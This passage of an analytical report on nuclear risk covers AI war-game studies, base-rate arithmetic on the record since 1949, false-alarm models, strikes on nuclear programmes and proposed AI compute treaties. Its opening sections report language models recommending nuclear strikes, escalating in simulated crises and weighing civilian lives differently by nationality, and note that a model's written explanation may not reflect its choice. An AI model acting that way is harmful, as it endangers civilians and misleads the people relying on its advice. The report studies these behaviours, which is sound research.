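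Payne's 95% is much higher, but it is for whole games, which averaged about 31 choices between the two players. If the choices were independent, a 1.9% chance of nuclear use at each one would lead to nuclear use in about 45% of such games. The rest of the gap could come from Payne's scoring, his scenarios or an opponent who also escalates. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, so their study doesn't replicate Payne's or test how a model responds to an opponent's threat.

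The answers were also unstable, with all five runs producing the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

Newer models can be just as sensitive to wording. For an informal test in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy an enemy missile battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians but save 1,000 of its own. Sonnet struck in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran another game in which AI players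 led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, but nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

### What players reveal when nobody dies

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between AI models provide evidence about the models, not about human leaders. The models learned from writing that covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private. A model trained on their public statements may therefore learn a misleading picture of how leaders decide.

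Payne replies that if the models were simply copying Cold War history, they would all have managed crises carefully, and they did not. This shows that the training texts don't lead to a single way of playing, but different models could still have learned from different parts of them. There is also some direct evidence that models are poor substitutes for people. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options.

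The lack of real deaths affects human games too. Players may take risks they would avoid in office, which makes the restraint in Pauly's records more impressive. They may also hold back to look responsible in front of colleagues. Panda and Reddie still see value in human games because players reveal how they reason under pressure and can explain themselves afterwards. Organisers can learn which warnings players ignored and which arguments changed their minds, but not how often a real president would launch.

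AI war games can help researchers study the models themselves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would use them to look for dangerous behaviour in models that might influence decisions, but not to guide military planning or policy. For example, GPT-5.2's response to certain defeat fits Jervis's point that a cornered government is harder to deter. A researcher could test this argument by keeping the scenario fixed and changing only the consequences of losing. Even then, a model's written explanation might not show why it made its choice. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately but did little about it.

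## What decades without a nuclear exchange can show by themselves

Since the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, at least two countries have been able to fight a nuclear war with each other, and none has. People who trust deterrence often treat this as proof that it has worked. The strength of that argument can be assessed with simple arithmetic, without archives or war games.

### What 77 years can rule out

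Suppose the chance of a nuclear exchange is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through the 77 years from 1949 to 2026 without one is

(1 − p)^77

| Annual risk | Chance of 77 years without an exchange |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 3% | 10% |

If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of having avoided a nuclear exchange so far would be roughly even. At the usual 5% significance level, the record rules out annual risks above about 3.8%. A risk just under that limit would still make an exchange more likely than not within 18 years.

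Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much more likely one made the observed outcome than the other did. The peaceful record had a 93% chance under a 0.1% risk and a 46% chance under a 1% risk, so it favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now favour the 0.1% risk by about two to one, while someone who started out favouring the 1% risk by nine to one should still favour it by more than four to one.

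Over the next hundred years, a 0.1% annual risk gives a 10% chance of an exchange, and a 1% annual risk gives a 63% chance. The world would have to go about 330 years without an exchange, counted from 1949, before that record was twenty times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. Steward similarly writes that nothing in the current data can distinguish a nuclear war every 100 years from one every 10,000.

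The record is stronger evidence against high estimates. It favours an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 3% by almost ten to one, which suggests that nuclear war was not bound to happen within a generation.

### If the risk rises and falls

The annual risk of a nuclear exchange has surely not been constant. Suppose it was one in three in 1962, the low end of Kennedy's estimate for the Cuban missile crisis, and 0.1% in every other year. The chance of 77 years without an exchange would then be 62%, the same as with a steady risk of about 0.6% a year. We therefore can't tell from the record alone which pattern is closer to the truth. If the risk did vary this way, a calm year is six times safer than the steady rate implies, and a crisis like Cuba is more than fifty times as dangerous. The number of nuclear-armed states has also grown from two to nine, so the early years may be a poor guide to the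 risk in 2026.

The formula also treats the years as 77 separate tests. If deterrence is tested only in severe crises, there have been far fewer tests, and the answer depends heavily on which crises count. Steward counts three: Cuba in 1962, the Middle East in 1973 and Kargil in 1999. Even if each had carried a 10% risk of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all three would have been 73%. Wieninger examined 17 crises between nuclear powers, and at 10% each the chance of getting through them all would have been 17%.

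Surviving one crisis may also change how dangerous the next one is. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, which probably made later crises safer. But a government that took a risk and suffered no harm may be more willing to take it again.

### What near misses add

Engineers have a similar problem with nuclear power plants and spacecraft, which rarely fail. As Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, they estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened by studying the sequences of events that could lead to it. For nuclear war, the annual risk from one such sequence is the number of near misses it produces each year multiplied by the chance that each one ends in an exchange.

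Bennett counts thirteen close calls involving a possible accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation, or about one every six years. If each had a 1% chance of ending in an exchange, these incidents would add a risk of about 0.2% a year. If the chance was 10%, they would add 1.7%. The count is fairly reliable compared with the chance that a close call ends in an exchange, which nobody has observed. By the same 5% standard, thirteen close calls without an exchange rule out only a chance above about 21% per close call.

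Bennett also lists twelve episodes in which leaders considered using nuclear weapons, but only four involved a main opponent that also had them. The other eight are better evidence of the risk of nuclear use than of the risk of an exchange.

Governments have good reasons to hide their close calls, so the true number is probably higher than the known one. That does not necessarily mean the risk was higher, because the hidden incidents did not lead to war either. If there were really 130 close calls, they happened ten times as often as the known count suggests, but each was also much less likely to end in an exchange. The number of independent checks that still stood between each incident and disaster matters more than the number of incidents.

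### A model built from false alarms

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler tried to estimate the probability of one route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia launches missiles because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. They used a fault tree, a diagram that shows which smaller failures must combine to cause a disaster.

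In the model, a mistaken launch in calm times takes three failures in a row. A false alarm must be serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers must pass it up to a missile attack conference, and leaders must then decide to launch. In a crisis, a lesser alarm can be enough if officers fail to dismiss it before time runs out to decide. The model also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for the other's missiles, but this adds little to the total.

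| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis each year | 0–6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | Cuba, 1962 |
| Lesser alarms | 43–255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Serious alarms | None or two a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Average time to dismiss a lesser alarm | 1–6 minutes | Earlier studies |
| Chance that leaders launch after a top-level false alarm in calm times | One in three on average | The 1995 Norwegian rocket, when Russia did not launch |
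| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | No known cases |

The time leaders have to assess an alarm matters because the chance that it is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average number of minutes needed to dismiss one. If y is 3.5 and leaders have 16 minutes, about 1% of alarms will still be unresolved when time runs out. A missile from a nearby submarine might leave almost no time, and then nearly all alarms would still be unresolved.

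Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing new inputs from these ranges each time. The median annual risk of inadvertent war was 0.9% and the mean was 2%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range. When they assumed that leaders would never launch in calm times, the median fell to 0.3%.

Much of that spread comes from guessing how likely leaders would be to launch. Suppose a crisis begins in one year out of 50 and always brings one alarm that nobody can dismiss in time. The annual risk is then 0.02% if leaders would launch in one such case in a hundred, and 1% if they would launch in half of them. Barrett and colleagues had no cases to go on, so they gave every value from 0 to 100% equal weight. As a result, the model's leaders launch half the time on average, which seems high for people who could wait and retaliate later with submarines.

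They acknowledge that some inputs are probably too high, but also that the model leaves out many ways a war could start, so the total could still be too low. Their false alarm figures were already thirty years old, and they assumed that Russia's warning system worked much like the American one.

The model is more useful for comparing safety measures, because the same guesses affect both sides of each comparison. The median falls from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and to 0.5% if each takes its forces off alert half the time. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) presents a broader model but does not use it to calculate a probability.

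### Whether survivors can trust the record

Another objection is that the record was bound to look peaceful. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years, so perhaps we can't infer anything about the risk from the years without one.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this idea mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. In their example, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, about 500 would have the eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have people, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance is therefore 5.5 times the rate in the survivors'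 histories, and the gap grows as the disaster gets deadlier.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He shows that someone who already knows the risk should expect survivors to have seen few disasters. But someone who knows only the history has to infer the risk from it, and survival is itself evidence of low risk, because people are more likely to survive where disasters are rare. Thomas shows that this evidence lowers the risk estimate by exactly as much as the supposed correction raises it. He also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened there. She has no survivorship bias to correct and essentially the same evidence about eruptions as someone on Earth, so both should reach the same estimate.

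*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, makes a similar point with Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player who pulls the trigger and survives has almost certainly picked the safer gun, even though a dead player could not have noticed the result. A commenter objected that survivors see only the outcomes they survive. The post responds by adding a second round. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1% for one who plans to switch. Thomas and the post seem right, since a player who ignored the evidence of the first round would be much more likely to die in the second.

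Even if they are wrong, the anthropic shadow would matter little for a limited nuclear exchange, because most people would survive and remember it. Suppose the annual risk is 1% and an exchange would kill 5% of humanity. If we replace the 10% survival chance in the volcano example with 95%, the survivors' record understates the chance of an exchange by only about 2%. If half of humanity died, the true chance would be about 1.5 times the chance estimated from the record. The objection is strong only for a war that left almost nobody alive.

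### What experts and forecasters estimate

Because the record leaves so much open, researchers have also asked people to estimate the risk. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey of experts, run for the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants were asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. They included nuclear policy experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

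Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys. The events differ in severity, so the rates are only roughly comparable:

| Who and when | Event | Median forecast | Approximate annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
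| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |
| 401 members of the public, 2024 | The same | 10% | 0.5% |

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. In the 2024 survey, a quarter of the experts gave 1% or less and another quarter gave at least 18.5%, or about 1% a year. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within six months, so nobody knows whether they are better than the experts at forecasting two decades ahead. The record since 1949 is hardly any help in choosing between the groups. If the 2024 medians had applied throughout that period, the record would be only about 1.2 times as likely under the superforecasters' rate as under the experts'.

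Estimates for a single month can differ even more. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London in the following month (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). Their answers ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 forecasting project, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%, and listed an accident or false alarm as the most likely cause of escalation.

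In the 2024 survey, people who gave low estimates pointed out that nobody had used nuclear weapons since 1945, so adding their forecasts to the historical record would count some of the same evidence twice. People who gave high estimates cited current conflicts, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control.

About half of the experts would raise their estimate if a nuclear weapon went off by accident before 2030. Roughly 15% of participants would lower it, because they thought the shock might lead governments to make their weapons safer.

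### A known risk would not reveal its cause

Suppose researchers somehow learned that the risk of a nuclear exchange since 1949 had been 0.1% a year, which would mean a 7% chance of at least one over the whole period. To credit nuclear threats with keeping the risk that low, they would also need to know what it would have been without the threats.

The effect of nuclear threats has to be judged against a world in which the same countries had nuclear weapons but did not threaten each other with them. A world without the weapons is the wrong comparison, because its risk of a nuclear exchange is zero by definition. Suppose the actual annual risk, with threats, has been 0.1%. If the annual risk without threats had been 2%, there would have been a 79% chance of an exchange by now, and threats probably prevented one. If it had also been 0.1%, threats made no difference to the risk. If it had been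 0.01%, the chance of an exchange by now would have been under 1%, and threats made the world more dangerous.

Steward notes that major powers had other reasons to avoid war, including the wealth they stood to lose and their economic dependence on each other. The contentment Mueller describes and the taboo Tannenwald describes could also have kept the risk down. An exact figure for the risk would not show whether any of these or fear of retaliation kept it down, because each could have produced the same 77 years without an exchange.

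## Military force against nuclear weapons programmes

Some governments have tried to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons by destroying the reactors and factories that could make them. These attacks are the closest precedent for destroying facilities that an AI compute treaty would forbid. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names the nuclear non-proliferation system as one model for restricting computing power. That system relies on inspections and sanctions, and governments that bombed nuclear sites have mostly acted outside it.

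### Enforcing the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, accepts five of its members as nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, under which they declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let its inspectors check it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

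If an NPT member breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's 35-nation board can report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions and, under the UN Charter, authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which are also the five countries the NPT recognises as nuclear-armed, can veto these steps. The NPT itself does not authorise an attack. It also lets members leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

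Iran's case went through most of these stages. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. A 2015 agreement lifted them in return for limits on Iran's programme, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran later exceeded the limits. On 12 June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, without the Council's authorisation.

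The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* argues that tolerating attacks on suspected weapons sites has weakened both nuclear safeguards and the NPT. Influential governments have resisted a general ban on attacking civilian nuclear sites, although India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's.

### The reactors in Iraq and Syria

Osirak was a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful use, under IAEA safeguards. Israeli leaders believed Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The IAEA's director general said the raid was also "an attack on the Agency's safeguards" (quoted in Fuhrmann, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*). Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back.

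Scholars still dispute whether Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, point out that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. But according to Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (International Security, 2011), later evidence shows that Iraq wanted Osirak for the experience it would provide, and did not intend to make bomb plutonium there. She finds that the attack set off a much more determined effort to get nuclear weapons. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was close to being able to build a bomb. Inspectors, who had been able to visit Osirak, knew little about the programme that replaced it.

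American aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear sites during the 1991 Gulf War, but many bombs missed, and some sites escaped because the United States did not know where they were or that they existed. UN inspectors found and dismantled much of the programme afterwards. When Iraq obstructed them, the United States fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant in January 1993, significantly setting back one of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium. Of all the attacks, this strike came closest to using force to support inspections. A larger American and British bombing campaign in December 1998 hit only one site that mattered to the nuclear programme. The inspectors had left just before it began and did not return for almost four years.

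In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The reactor had not started operating. Syria did not retaliate, and it bulldozed the ruins, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more. Few leaders condemned the attack, and there is no public evidence that Syria tried to rebuild the reactor. Like Iraq with Osirak, Syria had concentrated its programme in one place, which made it an easy target.

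### Stuxnet

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at great speed to separate its isotopes. Stuxnet changed their speed until some broke, while operators saw normal readings. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it, although neither government has admitted this.

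Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, probably because of the Stuxnet computer worm. Its stock of enriched uranium kept growing anyway. The sabotage killed nobody. Iran did not retaliate immediately, probably in part because it did not know at first that it had been attacked. For the same reason, the sabotage would have been useless as a public warning to stop enriching.

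### The attacks on Iran since June 2025

Iran had spread its programme over several sites, some of them underground. Israel bombed these sites during a 12-day war in June 2025, which the United States joined by attacking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, then suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

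The largest uncertainty is what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% as of 13 June 2025, not far below the roughly 90% usually used in weapons. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that this could be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. The IAEA cannot establish how much of the uranium Iran has now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

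Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a longer war in which they hit Tehran, other cities and nuclear sites. Iran attacked Israel and American bases with missiles and drones, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route. Xinhua's *Iran's nuclear industry never stopped* (2026) reports a ceasefire on 8 April, a June memorandum on ending the war, and then 60 days of talks that ended without a final deal. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that the draft memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a temporary waiver of sanctions. In November Iran ruled out sending the uranium abroad.

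Inspectors have still not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. They have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

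On 8 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the country's nuclear industry had never stopped and that giving up enrichment was unacceptable. He has reason to exaggerate, and nobody can check his claim without inspectors. The same day, International Business Times' *Iran is Refusing to Engage in Nuclear Talks* (2026) reported that Iran was quickly expanding an underground site at Behjatabad.

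The attacks clearly reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium. They also caused the IAEA to lose track of Iran's highly enriched uranium, the material that matters most for a bomb. How long they delayed an Iranian bomb depends largely on whether Iran can still reach that uranium and has somewhere secret to enrich it further, so any precise figure for the delay is a guess.

### Attacks that governments considered and rejected

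President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb and seriously considered using force to prevent it. The options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow raised the Chinese programme with Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

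Fuhrmann attributes the decision partly to the expected military costs. China had no nuclear weapons yet, so the danger was a wider war in Asia. The benefits looked limited too, because a State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance enough to justify high risks.

In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. Inspectors had found irregularities, and North Korea had announced that it would leave the NPT. William Perry, then defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". American intelligence thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea's artillery was a more certain danger, because it could bombard Seoul. The crisis ended after former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang and the United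 States and North Korea negotiated the Agreed Framework, which froze the plutonium programme in return for power reactors and fuel. The agreement collapsed in the early 2000s, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

Fear of retaliation therefore mattered in both cases, but mostly fear of a conventional war. Several other governments dropped similar plans:

| Who and when | Target | What got in the way |
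|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1970s | South Africa's Y Plant | Washington would not help |
| India, 1982–87 | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | Officials feared international condemnation, among other things |
| Libya, after the Osirak raid | Israel's Dimona reactor | Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping |
| United States, 2007 | Syria's al-Kibar reactor | President George W. Bush expected "severe blowback" from an attack without warning |

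Of the attacks that were considered but not carried out, India's planned raid on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta came closest to happening. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved it, then called it off at the last minute. Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites during the same period, so a raid could easily have started a war.

### When states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) is the first large statistical study of these decisions. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons, or seriously considered it. They counted an attack as seriously considered if, for example, a leader authorised it but it never took place, or asked another country to help.

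Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or consider doing so, when they felt highly threatened by it. Governments were also more likely to do so if the target was highly authoritarian, or if the two countries had a history of violent conflict or differing foreign policy interests. States attacked nuclear facilities sixteen times between 1942 and 2007, mostly during wars already under way. Fuhrmann and Kreps class only Osirak and al-Kibar as peacetime attacks. Every target was a non-democracy, although several democracies also built or considered building nuclear weapons.

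More surprisingly, the study found that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation did not deter attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the American decisions on China and North Korea. One possible explanation is that the study examines plans as well as attacks. If a government seriously considers bombing a reactor but decides against it for fear of war, a measure that counts plans and attacks together will miss the effect of that fear. The number of attacks is also small, so a statistical test could easily miss a real effect.

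In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the media suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged direct attacks in 2024, before the June 2025 war. The war therefore fits the pattern in their data better than it fits their forecast.

### Why the record says little about nuclear-armed targets

Nearly all of these attacks fell on states without nuclear weapons. The study by Fuhrmann and Kreps excludes nuclear-armed targets, so it cannot test this pattern. In at least one exception outside their data, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, when Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The missiles landed nowhere near the reactor. Governments have also considered attacking nuclear-armed states. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet officials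 hinted at a strike on Chinese nuclear sites in 1969.

Sobek, Foster and Robison, in *Conventional Wisdom?* (2012), found that a state's risk of attack rises as it gets closer to a bomb and drops sharply once it has one. Deterrence would explain the drop, but so would the difficulty of disarming a nuclear state. Destroying a reactor can stop a state from building its first bomb. Once the state has several, an attacker would also have to find and destroy the weapons, so an attack is harder and achieves less even if nobody fears retaliation.

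No attack on a nuclear programme has led to nuclear use, but this is very weak evidence about what would happen if a nuclear-armed state were attacked. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so their cases don't show how often nuclear-armed states would use them. The main remaining case is the Scuds fired at Dimona. Even if nuclear-armed states answered half of such attacks with nuclear weapons, there would have been an even chance of no nuclear response to that one.

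An attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities could also provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike if that state's leaders thought their arsenal was the next target. Russia did not respond this way when Ukraine attacked its bombers, but it was still able to retaliate with its other forces. The attacker could also use nuclear weapons first, as the American options against China show.

### Whether attacks delay the bomb or hasten it

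Supporters of attacks reply that delay is valuable because a government may fall, lose interest or make a deal before it gets a bomb. The Syrian case supports them. Four years after Israel destroyed the reactor at al-Kibar, Syria was in a civil war, and Islamic State later captured the surrounding area.

Critics argue that an attack convinces the target and other governments that only a finished bomb will keep them safe. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this effect is strongest in countries that have already mastered the technology, since they can rebuild quickly and their officials have more at stake in the programme. A country just starting out may instead decide that a bomb is not worth building. The most successful attacks have come early in a programme, but that is also when the attacker has the weakest claim to self-defence.

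The evidence that attacks change how other states build their nuclear programmes is stronger than the evidence that attacks persuade more states to seek the bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought Iran had probably learned from the attacks on Osirak and al-Kibar to disperse its sites. North Korean state media said in 2016 that the governments of Iraq and Libya had fallen after losing or giving up their nuclear programmes. But North Korea had begun its own programme long before either government fell, and by 2016 it already had the bomb and an interest in justifying it.

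Whether a delay is worth it depends on how much the attack strengthens the target's determination. Suppose a country has a 30% chance of building a bomb if nobody attacks it. An attack delays the programme by three years, and in each of those years there is a 10% chance that something ends it. The programme then has a 73% chance of surviving the delay. If the attack leaves the country no more determined than before, the chance of a bomb falls to about 22%. If the attack raises the initial chance from 30% to 60%, the overall chance rises to about 44%. The attack makes a bomb less likely only if the initial chance stays below about 41%.

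Fuhrmann adds that governments tend to exaggerate what they gain by stopping a rival from getting nuclear weapons, because such weapons are poor tools for blackmail. His argument is weaker for a government that fears nuclear attack more than blackmail, as Israel's did in 1981.

Braut-Hegghammer thinks a state that is attacked will probably continue its nuclear programme unless the attacks come with some answer to its security fears. She also doubts that repeated strikes are a lasting solution. In Iran, eight months passed between the first war and the second, and the talks after the second war produced no final agreement on the uranium.

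## How proposed AI compute treaties would be enforced

An AI compute treaty would cap, monitor or ban large uses of AI compute, the advanced chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI focus on compute partly because a large data centre is much harder to hide than the 440 kilograms of enriched uranium that inspectors have lost track of in Iran. The aim is usually to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Supporters fear that nobody could control such a system, or that one country could use it to dominate the others.

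No AI compute treaty is in force. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments also planned to share methods for testing new models, but that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. The talks include no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

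### What a treaty would forbid

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI models by capability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. They limit computation instead, because governments can count chips and only a few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. China's growing chip industry is a partial exception to this concentration.

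The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10^24 | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical technology |

The ban would cover some existing models, such as V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained using about 3 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using older models but could not train them much further.

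Within 120 days, governments would also have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A group of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

That margin would not last if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, training that initially took 16 chips two years would take them about 81 days after two years of progress, and nine days after four. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips, which is probably its most intrusive provision.

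Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual, six-stage route to the full agreement. The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed on resembles a measure in the second stage, and limits on training come in the third.

### How inspectors would look for violations

Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide because of their size and power consumption, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find these, governments would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum.

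At declared sites, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. They could also require slow connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so the operator could still serve customers but could not easily train a new model. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

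Governments could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. Once the treaty's governing council approved the request, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

The research ban would be harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them. But they admit that a handful of people developing a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

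### From sanctions to airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known call for enforcing such limits by military force in a March 2023 article for TIME. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He also wrote that preventing human extinction from AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

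Yudkowsky later explained that he was not proposing nuclear strikes on data centres. He meant that governments should be prepared to carry out a conventional strike even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation. In his view, such a threat would not deter a government that expected the data centre to kill everyone, and that government should make this clear in advance so that nobody started a war by misjudging it.

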